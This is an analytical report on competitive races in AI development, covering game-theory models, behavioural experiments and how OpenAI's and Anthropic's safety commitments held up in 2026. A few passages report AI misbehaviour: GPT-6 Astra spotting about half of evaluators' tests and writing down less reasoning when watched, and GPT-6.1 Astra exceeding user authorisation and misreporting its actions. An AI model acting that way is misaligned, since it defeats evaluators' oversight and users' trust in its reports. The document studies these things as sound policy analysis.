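If B is careful, A gets 4 by being fast and 3 by being careful. If B is fast, A gets 1 by being fast and 0 by being careful. A does better by being fast in both cases, and so does B, so both choose to be fast and get 1 each. They would have got 3 each if both had been careful.

A small change in the payoffs produces an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt.

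| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A is fast | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A now does best by being careful too. A's only reason to be fast is the fear that B will be fast.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, give a general condition for when a developer, A, benefits from being careful while competing with another developer, B. Let p be the chance that B is careful. The outcome is worth a to A if both are careful, b if only A is, c if only B is, and d if neither is. A does better on average by being careful if p × a + (1 − p) × b is greater than p × c + (1 − p) × d.

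In the assurance game above, A does better by being careful if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to be careful. Inspections, published test results or a good record could be enough to persuade it. In the prisoner's dilemma, even if A is certain that B will be careful, it gets 3 for being careful and 4 for being fast, so somebody has to change the payoffs. A fine of 2 for being fast would be enough, since A would then get 2 instead of 4 against a careful rival, and −1 instead of 1 against a fast one. Askell and colleagues note that any change that solves the prisoner's dilemma would also solve the assurance game, but the reverse is not true.

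Repeated rounds encourage care, because a developer that cuts corners in one round can expect its rival to do the same in the next. If B would respond to a single lapse by A by being fast in every later round, A's best choice depends on how likely another round is. With the payoffs in the first table, A does at least as well by staying careful if that chance is at least one in three. But Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid AI progress would make the race more like a single round.

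The risk of catastrophe can also change which choice is best for a developer. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, has sliders that let readers enter their own probability of doom. In the first table, suppose being fast against a careful rival carries some chance of a catastrophe that leaves A with nothing. If that chance is above 25%, the payoff of 4 for being fast is worth less on average than the 3 for being careful, so A prefers to be careful if B is. But A also needs to know that B sees the danger, and that B knows A sees it. RAND reaches a similar conclusion with its own model of the race, where incentives favour acceleration until coordination is based on "a common knowledge of the global risks".

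### Racing to the Precipice

These games offer only two choices, so they cannot show how much safety a developer would give up. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams that can each choose any safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Each team's capability c is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first powerful AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

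A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ sets how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Giving up all precautions adds only 1 to a team's score in the race, so doing so rarely decides the winner if μ is large.

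Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the gain is εse/μ. But the team would have won one time in n without the cut, and in those cases the cut makes its AI less likely to work, a loss of ε/n. The team stops cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en).

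The table gives the results for this case and two others. In the formulas, x is the winner's capability, Δ is its lead over the second team, and k = e(n − 1) + 1. If a formula gives a safety level above 1, the winner takes full precautions.

| What each team knows | Winner's safety level | Chance of disaster before anyone knows who is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | μ/(en) | 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en |
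| Its own capability | x/k | 1 − μn/((n + 1)k), or kⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) if μ is at least k |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)), plus (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ) if μ is at least e |

Take two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2, whose capabilities turn out to be 1.6 and 1.2. If neither team knows either capability, both choose full safety and there is no disaster. If each knows only its own capability, the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.8 and wins, with a 20% chance of disaster. If both capabilities are public, the stronger team knows its lead is only 0.4. At any safety level above 0.4, the weaker team could overtake it by taking even fewer precautions. The stronger team therefore chooses 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

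Public information would have made this race safer if the teams had been far apart in capability. At 1.6 and 0.5, the leader could take full precautions and still win. But close races outweigh lopsided ones in the average, as the first row below shows.

| Teams and enmity, with μ = 2 | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
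| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, less enmity always lowers the risk. More teams usually raise it, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. With e = 0.5 and μ = 4, for example, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%, because only weak teams cut corners on safety and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field.

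The effect of information also depends on the conditions. If skill matters little and enmity is moderate (μ = 0.5 and e = 0.5), two teams that know everything are safer than two that each know only their own capability.

Enmity can also determine whether rivals face a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), two countries can race or observe a moratorium. Racing makes a country more likely to win but makes its AI less safe. If the winner's AI is safe, the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so W works like enmity. Suppose the countries start level, racing raises a country's chance of beating a rival that holds back from 50% to 73%, and a racing country's AI is safe 85% of the time rather than always. If W is below about 0.21, each country prefers the moratorium whatever the other does. Between about 0.21 and 0.47, they are in an assurance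 game, and above about 0.47, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to share the benefits of winning could therefore partly substitute for enforcement, if the loser believed it.

### When rivals can respond

The finding that information is dangerous raises a concern about Amodei's plan, in which embedded evaluators would report on what happens inside companies. But the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their safety level only once, so they can use information only to decide how much safety to give up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two companies that can change speed at any moment and reaches a more encouraging conclusion.

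In the model, safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than a company at full speed. Disaster is a risk only while the leading company is ahead of safety research, and it would end both companies' profits. If the risk is low, the companies race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium (a set of choices that neither company can improve on alone), but a form of pacing is. Companies that are level with each other then advance together, and no faster than safety research once they catch up with it. If the risk is in between, both outcomes are possible, much as in an assurance game.

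Suppose both companies' profits would grow by 20% a year if they raced, and safety research advances at half their full speed. Keeping pace with safety research would limit their growth to 10% a year. They would prefer this only if racing were as bad for them as a constant disaster risk of at least 10% a year. A company that put the risk at 2% would see no reason to slow down, however well it could observe its rival. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain because the companies give up less growth. But if the risk is low enough, they race even when safety research is almost as fast as they are.

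Hidden progress makes pacing harder, since a company that secretly speeds up can build a lead before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that transparency about internal models is important. Their result seems a better guide to 2026 than that of *Racing to the Precipice*, because frontier companies release models every few months and have time to respond to one another. The earlier paper better describes a final sprint in which nobody has time to respond. Evaluators could reduce the danger by reporting mainly whether a company is keeping to an agreed pace, and saying less about exactly how close it is to its rivals.

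### More companies, less safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that competition can be harmful in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), even though economists usually expect it to benefit customers. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. The paper assumes that being first is enormously valuable, and that an unsafe AGI could cause a catastrophe that hits everyone. Each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

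Above a critical number of companies, they keep racing even though each can expect achieving AGI to do it more harm than good. Suppose the prize is worth 10 to a company, a catastrophe is worth −100, and the chance of catastrophe is 15%. Winning is then worth −6.5 on average, so the company would prefer that nobody build AGI. But if its rival builds it anyway, staying out is worth −15. If joining the race gives the company a 50% chance of the prize and raises the risk to 16%, joining is worth about −11.8, which is still better than staying out. Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three researchers work, says this helps explain why the heads of AI companies warn about the technology while investing billions in it.

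Most of the potential loss doesn't affect that choice, because the company would suffer from a catastrophe its rival caused even if it stayed out. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the strongest version of this argument, that the shared catastrophe "cancels out" of the conditions that decide when to race. In the example it doesn't quite cancel, because joining adds a percentage point of risk. If it added five points, joining would be worth −16 and the company would stay out. So the argument is weakest for companies that believe their own conduct substantially affects the overall danger, as most frontier companies appear to.

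Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on how many companies are competing. Below the critical number of companies, extra resources make AGI safer because each company can do more safety work as well as move faster. Above that number, they make AGI more dangerous. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A cautious government project could also help by giving the private companies a reason to be more careful. However, a market with two or three developers would concentrate power and probably raise prices.

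Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify the harm from racing. In the paper's scenario, three companies divide their compute between research, safety and customers while AI goes from automating the work of machine-learning engineers to surpassing the best human experts at everything. If they race, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that serves their joint interests, it takes 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%. The 18 months and 75% are starting figures taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, not a forecast.

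Companies race faster because they compete for the prize and because each bears only part of the danger its own speed adds. Removing the competition for the prize first eliminates over 90% of the difference in risk, but averaged over both orders of removal, this competition accounts for 65%. That average falls to 44% if racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%.

These shares are less reliable than they look because Gan has no direct measure of how much a company's speed improves its chance of the prize. He instead assumes a fast race, in which companies put half their compute into research, and calculates how much speed must improve their chances to cause it. If the transition takes less than about 13 months, or the risk at full speed is below about 12%, no value produces that result.

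Gan's policy results depend less on the exact split. If one company slows to the agreed pace alone, its rivals slow only part of the way. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about a company that can credibly commit to slowing down. They expect its rivals to slow down too, but find that this works only in some environments. Making every company spend a quarter of its compute on safety would still leave a 53.6% chance of catastrophe in Gan's main scenario. He is therefore sceptical of the White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. Its audits might improve safety, but it sets no limit on speed, so each company would gain as much as before from going faster.

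### The rush to release

A company can also compete by choosing when to launch a finished product. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, studies this as a preemption game, in which each player wants to act just before the other. In the game, two companies develop models that steadily improve, and whichever releases first gets the larger share of the market. Customers pay for quality, and a better model is also safer.

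The table shows the release time in the model's own units and the released model's quality as a percentage of the best possible. Qi works out the release times for a 70% market share, for a company without a rival, and for society as a whole. The other two rows come from solving the same equation with a smaller advantage for the first company.

| Situation | Release time | Quality at release |
|---|---|---|
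| First company gets 70% of the market | 0.38 | 32% |
| First company gets 55% | 1.05 | 65% |
| First company gets 51% | 1.67 | 81% |
| No rival | 2.40 | 91% |
| Best for society | 2.64 | 93% |

A company without a rival waits almost as long as society would want, because it earns more from a better product. Competition removes this restraint even when the first company to release gets only a slightly larger share of the market. The table probably exaggerates the effect, since real companies can improve a model after release and win back customers who left. But it shows that demand for quality may not be enough to make companies wait if customers are slow to switch.

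Qi finds that a compulsory delay can make released models worse. If a company has to freeze its model while a regulator reviews it, each company submits earlier to keep its place in the queue. With the 70% share and a delay of 0.19, companies would still release at 0.38, but with a model whose quality had stopped improving at 17%. This is a serious objection to a review that freezes the model, but it applies less to Amodei's waiting period, during which safety work could continue. Qi accepts that a delay improves quality if developers can keep working on the model. A minimum standard works better still in his model, because a company can't meet it by submitting sooner, but somebody has to define and measure it.

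Publishing a model has opposite effects in these two papers. Gan finds that if every company published its discoveries at once, they would all slow to the coordinated pace, because nobody could get ahead. Qi finds that when only the slower company gives its model away, the leader rushes to make money before the market changes. Qi's case is closer to the situation in 2026, when the leading American companies keep their best models closed and open-weight developers follow some months behind.

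### Experiments with people and AI models

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a racing game for money. They recruited 471 participants online, and 340 finished. In each round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more that round. The player in front at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them.

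A winner who had made unsafe choices could then lose everything. The chance of this rose with the proportion of unsafe rounds, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% in different groups. The researchers had predicted in advance that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. People's general willingness to gamble did not predict their choices either.

The scoring may explain why. If both players are safe for all nine rounds, they tie and get 59 points each. If one of them is unsafe once, that player finishes half a step ahead and gets 110.4 points. Even in the 90% group, one unsafe round in nine carries only a 10% chance of losing everything, so the player still averages about 99 points. The full 90% risk applied only to players who were unsafe in every round, so it did little to discourage a single unsafe round.

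In a further analysis they had not planned in advance, Fernández Domingos and Han found that a player's odds of making an unsafe choice were more than twice as high after the rival had made one. The evidence about falling behind is weaker, despite the paper's title. After a round in which both players had chosen safely, each step a player was ahead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this result was barely statistically significant. After a player's own unsafe choice, the relationship seemed to disappear or reverse.

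Everyone in the experiment had a rival, so it cannot show that competition itself made people less careful. Only the reckless player risked losing everything, so the experiment also does not show how people treat the risk of a shared catastrophe. It provides better evidence that recklessness spreads from one competitor to another, but a new experiment is needed to confirm that result.

The researchers also built an evolutionary model in which simulated players copy strategies that earn more. Some strategies are always safe or always unsafe, and others start with a safe or unsafe move and then copy the rival. With strong pressure to copy success, the model predicts unsafe choices 99.2% of the time at a maximum risk of 10%, 98.0% at 60% and 1.9% at 90%. Real players did not change their behavior this abruptly. The model matched them better once the researchers made imitation much noisier, which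 suggests that regulators should not count on a penalty having a sharp threshold above which everyone plays safe.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven AI models. Over the first five rounds, people made unsafe choices 56% of the time, compared with 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 73% to 83% for Google's Gemini models. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was behind, but GPT-5.4-nano made unsafe choices about 85% of the time regardless of its position. Adding players did not steadily raise or lower the risk.

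Some of the models probably did not understand the race. Pham and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. Changing the story around the game also changed the model's choices. These results are a reason to be careful about using AI players to predict what companies will do.

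### Do the assumptions hold?

Most of these models give the first developer a prize that its rivals can't win later. Askell and colleagues doubt that AI always works this way. A company that enters later can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies find that this is often worth more than being first. Companies may also keep competing to stay ahead without any single lead being decisive. This describes the chatbot market fairly well, since rivals soon match each new model. Recursive self-improvement could change that by turning a short lead into a permanent one, so the assumption of a single prize is most realistic in the case where an accident would do the most damage.

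The models also assume that safety slows development. In *Racing to the Precipice*, every point of safety takes away a point of score. Some real safety work puts a developer at little or no disadvantage. Training a model to follow instructions reliably, for example, also makes it more useful, so competition gives developers no reason to cut that work. Holding back a finished model for three months clearly does slow a developer down. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) treats the severity of this trade-off as one of three factors that determine how much a country will neglect safety, along with technical knowledge and enmity. Research that makes testing faster would thus help companies find more faults and make them less reluctant to look.

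The third assumption, that a disaster harms all the competitors, gives them a reason to cooperate. But much of the harm from today's AI falls on other people, such as the victims of fraud. If most of the damage falls on outsiders, both developers may prefer the outcome in which both are fast. In the first table, this would raise the 1s in the bottom right corner to, say, 5. Trust between A and B wouldn't help then, because they would already have what they want. Pressure to be safe would have to come from outside, as it does for drug companies. Askell and colleagues think those companies don't race to the bottom on safety mainly because regulators, courts and customers have made unsafe drugs expensive to sell.

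### The race to the top

Amodei thinks competition can supply some of this pressure without a regulator. If customers and staff favour careful companies, a developer can do better by being careful, whatever its rival does. Suppose a careful developer in the prisoner's dilemma above attracts extra business worth 2. Care is then worth 5 against a careful rival and 2 against a fast one, while speed is worth 4 and 1. The extra business removes the dilemma, just as the fine did.

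Amodei adds that other companies can adopt published safety techniques, and that detailed public reports on risks improve outside oversight. He says this influence is strongest when the careful company is in the lead. But he admits that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field, so a company might encourage its rivals to test more while leaving them less time to do it. None of the models measures which effect is larger.

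The reward also has to go to products that are actually safer. Askell and colleagues point out that customers can choose safer products only if they know which ones are safer, and few can judge this for a complex AI model. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank that studies national security, argues that the way a company sells AI can also raise or lower its customers' demand for safety and security. A bank that buys an AI agent may insist on evidence that the agent won't leak account details, while someone who uses a free chatbot may never ask for any.

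Customers have the most reason to pay for protection against harm to themselves. They have much less reason to pay for protection against a catastrophe that would hit them whichever company they bought from, so the race to the top is weakest against the most widely shared dangers. Customers also could not have chosen a safer alternative to the main model behind the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI had never sold that model. OpenAI's employees were better placed to object. For risks inside the laboratory, companies' need to attract and keep staff may therefore be a stronger reason to expect a race to the top than their need to please customers.

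## Do promises and rules hold under competitive pressure?

AI companies have published safety promises since 2023, and several were tested in 2026 as models became more dangerous and rivals drew closer. Most are if-then commitments, in which the company agrees to apply stronger safeguards if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous capability, and to hold the model back until those safeguards are ready. These promises are easy to keep when the safeguards are inexpensive or the dangerous level is far off, but hardest to keep when a rival is close behind and won't wait.

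### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, defines two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could create new routes to severe harm, so it needs safeguards during development too. If a model becomes capable of fully automated AI research, for example, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard.

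OpenAI's promise has an exception for competition, which the company summarised in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

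Rodriguez (2026), who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, paraphrases OpenAI's rule as "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well". Her paraphrase leaves out the conditions that limit the rule. Suppose criminals can already use a rival's model to do $100 million of damage a year. If OpenAI's model is no better at hacking, weakening its safeguards might add only $2 million, because most of those criminals would have used the rival's model anyway. If OpenAI's model is much better, weaker safeguards might add $50 million, and the rule would not apply.

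But OpenAI makes that estimate itself. An internal safety group advises, and the company's leaders decide. The requirement to stay more careful than the rival also gives less protection than it seems to, because the minimum falls whenever the rival becomes less careful. If every company adopted the same clause, the least careful one could lead the rest to lower their standards to just above its own.

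Competitors also affect OpenAI's ordinary decisions. When its safety group judges whether safeguards are good enough, it considers, among other things, the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. This is reasonable, since the harm a release adds depends on what is already available. But it also means a careless rival could influence a decision without OpenAI invoking the exception or announcing that it had.

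### The pledge Anthropic withdrew

In September 2023, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that would keep risks "below acceptable levels". Like OpenAI, however, Anthropic left itself an exception. A footnote said that it might lower the required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent measures.

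The promise changed Anthropic's behaviour while it lasted. To comply, the company built filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and in May 2025 it activated stricter protections called ASL-3. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of the first version, which is some evidence for Amodei's race to the top.

Anthropic had already begun to weaken its promise, however. In the same month that it activated ASL-3, it removed sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model, from the list of threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. It argued that the main danger was large numbers of people getting round a model's filters, and that few employees could steal a model. The argument is plausible, but the company narrowed the standard just when it had to comply. Two months earlier, it had dropped a commitment to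 define the tests for each level of danger by the time it developed models at the level below.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and withdrew the pledge to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its tests could not show conclusively whether a model had crossed a threshold. On biological weapons, for instance, models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could not claim that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that it was high. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to meet the highest standards alone, since RAND had judged the strongest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

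Competition was also behind the change. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in making "unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". In the new policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It adds that this had not yet happened, which means Anthropic gave up the pledge before the pledge had forced it to stop.

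### What Anthropic still promises

Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), separates what the company will do regardless of circumstances from what it thinks the whole industry should do. An appendix makes Anthropic's delays depend on how its competitors behave.

| Situation when Anthropic has a "highly capable" model | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead | Delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
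| All close competitors can make such an argument | Match or exceed their safeguards, and delay until it does |
| At least one close competitor cannot | No commitment to delay, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

The commitments don't cover the situation in the last row. Amodei says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a clear lead is unusual, and one careless competitor is enough to cancel the commitment in the second row. In the terms of the last section, Anthropic has promised to be careful in an assurance game if it has strong evidence that everyone else will be, but it has made no such promise for a prisoner's dilemma.

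The definition of "highly capable" matters too. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at no more than five times their cost. It also qualifies if using AI for AI research roughly doubles the overall pace of progress and seems likely to speed it up further. In July, Anthropic clarified that steady progress would not count, even if it would have been far slower without AI's help. METR's estimate that Anthropic had doubled its pace comes close to meeting the second test, but it covered only well-specified tasks, while the policy refers to AI capabilities as a whole. Anthropic decides whether a model meets the definition.

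The rewrite did add some obligations. Anthropic must publish regular risk reports, and outside experts must review those that cover highly capable models. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to represent the public interest in the company's governance, has been able to request a review and has had to approve the reviewers. These measures make it easier to see what Anthropic is doing, but they do not require it to stop.

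### OpenAI's pause before GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI faced its own Critical threshold within months of Anthropic's rewrite. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, it paused much of the research in which frontier models could run code or reach the internet. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in a forthcoming model, Astra, and that it was pausing the work on Astra that did not meet its new security rules.

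Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold, and the company gave no date for resuming it. It now monitored every reinforcement-learning run with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier model. If a monitor detected a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to stop the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

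OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored, and it reported that these measures delayed frontier research. Experts told Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) that the computing for OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI did not use its competitor clause in either August announcement, and it tightened its requirements while rivals were free to carry on.

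The pause was short, though. OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, that the model was at the Critical level. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra two days later, less than four weeks after it first said the model might be at that level. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the most capable model the company had broadly released, with much stronger protections against harmful hacking. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited group of organisations got access first and ordinary paying customers followed within days.

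This sequence is consistent with OpenAI's framework, which calls for a halt only until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI writes the standard and judges whether it has met it, so the halt can end as soon as OpenAI is satisfied. OpenAI was satisfied before the outside testers were. Rodriguez reports that they told the company they could not determine whether Astra was safe. The model recognised about half of their tests as tests, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone would read it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said on the day of the release that the company must be willing to slow down when its "confidence in safety is not sufficient".

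Later that month OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that the new model fell short in staying within what users had authorised and in accurately reporting what it had done. This was real restraint, but OpenAI gave up relatively little, because GPT-6 Astra was already on sale and paying customers dislike an agent that exceeds its instructions as much as regulators do.

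### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic has given up more time. Amodei says that it held back Mythos from February to June and, by his own estimate, probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to *Same Song, New Ticker* in the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches.

In November Anthropic announced that it had postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January so that it could better protect the weights and improve the model's alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. According to an Associated Press story carried by WSOC-TV, no particular incident prompted the decision, and Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, and adopted its 14-day wait before a new model can help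 build more capable ones.

If Anthropic leads its nearest rival by three months, a six-week delay uses up nearly half of that lead. Amodei called it "very substantial". But the company can keep improving and selling its existing models during the delay, and any effect on its position will appear only when the delayed model would have been ready. The 14-day wait sets a company back less. One that takes 120 days over each model would produce about a tenth fewer generations.

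Tech Trenches objects that outsiders cannot check the delay because they never saw Anthropic's original schedule and will not see when training starts. It still believes the schedule changed, because Anthropic told prospective investors about a delay of more than a month in a securities filing on 26 October, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. The same filing warned that safety measures could slow Anthropic relative to competitors. Investors seemed unworried, as the shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's essay, but some funds had to buy that day because a major stock index was adding the company.

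That autumn's releases put these delays in proportion. Freedom Bunker and Tech Trenches give the release dates for Google and Anthropic, and Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published in November, covers OpenAI's latest model.

| Date in 2026 | Release or restraint |
|---|---|
| 3 September | OpenAI begins releasing GPT-6 Astra |
| 22 September | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 |
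| 28 September | OpenAI says it is withholding GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Mid-October to 18 November | Google releases four Gemini 4 models |
| 9 November | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| By 17 November | OpenAI has released GPT-6.2 Astra |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces its training delay and its hold on general releases |

OpenAI withheld one version of Astra and released a stronger one about seven weeks later. Anthropic announced its hold three weeks after releasing two new models. The companies stopped particular models or stages of training, but frontier development as a whole continued.

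### What the evaluators can see

Embedded evaluators could answer much of the complaint that nobody can check the schedules. In September, Amodei promised them permanent access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, and the right to publish without the company's editorial control (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*).

The terms turned out a little narrower. In *An update on independent evaluators*, from October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had employee-like access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study or test AI models. Under the terms in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each works within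 an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Zvi Mowshowitz calls the original commitment excellent but thinks it has not fully held up in practice. Even a well-meaning company has trade secrets, and giving outsiders full access is expensive and annoying. The redactions are less worrying if readers can tell what kind of information is missing. Anthropic's policy on external reviews of its risk reports usefully requires the reviewer to state publicly whether the redactions are justified and whether anything hidden is relevant to a disagreement with the company. OpenAI could adopt the same rule without revealing any secrets.

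Evaluators' access has already produced a useful finding, published within weeks: METR found that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace, which was awkward for a company asking everyone to slow down. But the evaluators cannot stop a training run or a release, and their reports cannot trigger Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors until someone has comparable evidence about every close competitor, including Google.

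### The White House accord

The nearest thing to a promise by the whole American industry is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page document on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure they don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
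- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it as well.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

Each layer is meant to catch failures in the one before, and the outside auditor is the most important addition because companies have so far assessed themselves. But Business Standard reports that the accord does not name a common auditor or testing method, so a company could choose a lenient auditor, and outsiders would struggle to compare results. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which might eventually solve this.

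The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", and its text says the measures may eventually belong in law. On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on some deadlines. CNA (2026) reports that by 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a process for monitoring its models. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim to" have their board committees review compliance by the same day.

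No deadline has passed, so it is too early to say whether the signatories will keep their word. They had three months to hire an auditor, and several released frontier models during that time. The accord should be fairly easy to keep because it requires monitoring and repairs, which cost money, but does not require anyone to give up a lead.

### Restraint by order

The strongest restraint on AI companies in 2026 came from the US government, even though it opposes slowing down. In June, Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework that would give officials access to leading models for up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and the company could not restore them until 1 July. OpenAI then limited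 the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published in Lawfare in October, argues that the resulting system works like licensing.

Unlike Anthropic's own promises, the order bound the company regardless of what its rivals did. But officials could end it at their discretion, and did so after 19 days. Because it applied only to Anthropic, competitors could gain from it. Other developers could not tell from the order what would get their own models blocked, and *The Information* reported that as of early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Companies facing unpredictable restrictions may become cautious, but they may also learn to stay on good terms with officials.

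### State and European rules

California took a more transparent approach with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. A developer that significantly changes its framework must publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also call for such frameworks.

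These rules make a company's promises legally binding, but the company still decides what to promise. Had California's law applied to Anthropic's original pledge, the company could still have withdrawn it by publishing its reasons, which it did anyway. Companies also keep the legally required document separate from their voluntary policies, which leaves Anthropic free to revise its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to meet the Californian and European requirements, while some of its internal practices go further than the law requires. Because a state can enforce the legal document, a company has good reason to include only what it is sure of achieving.

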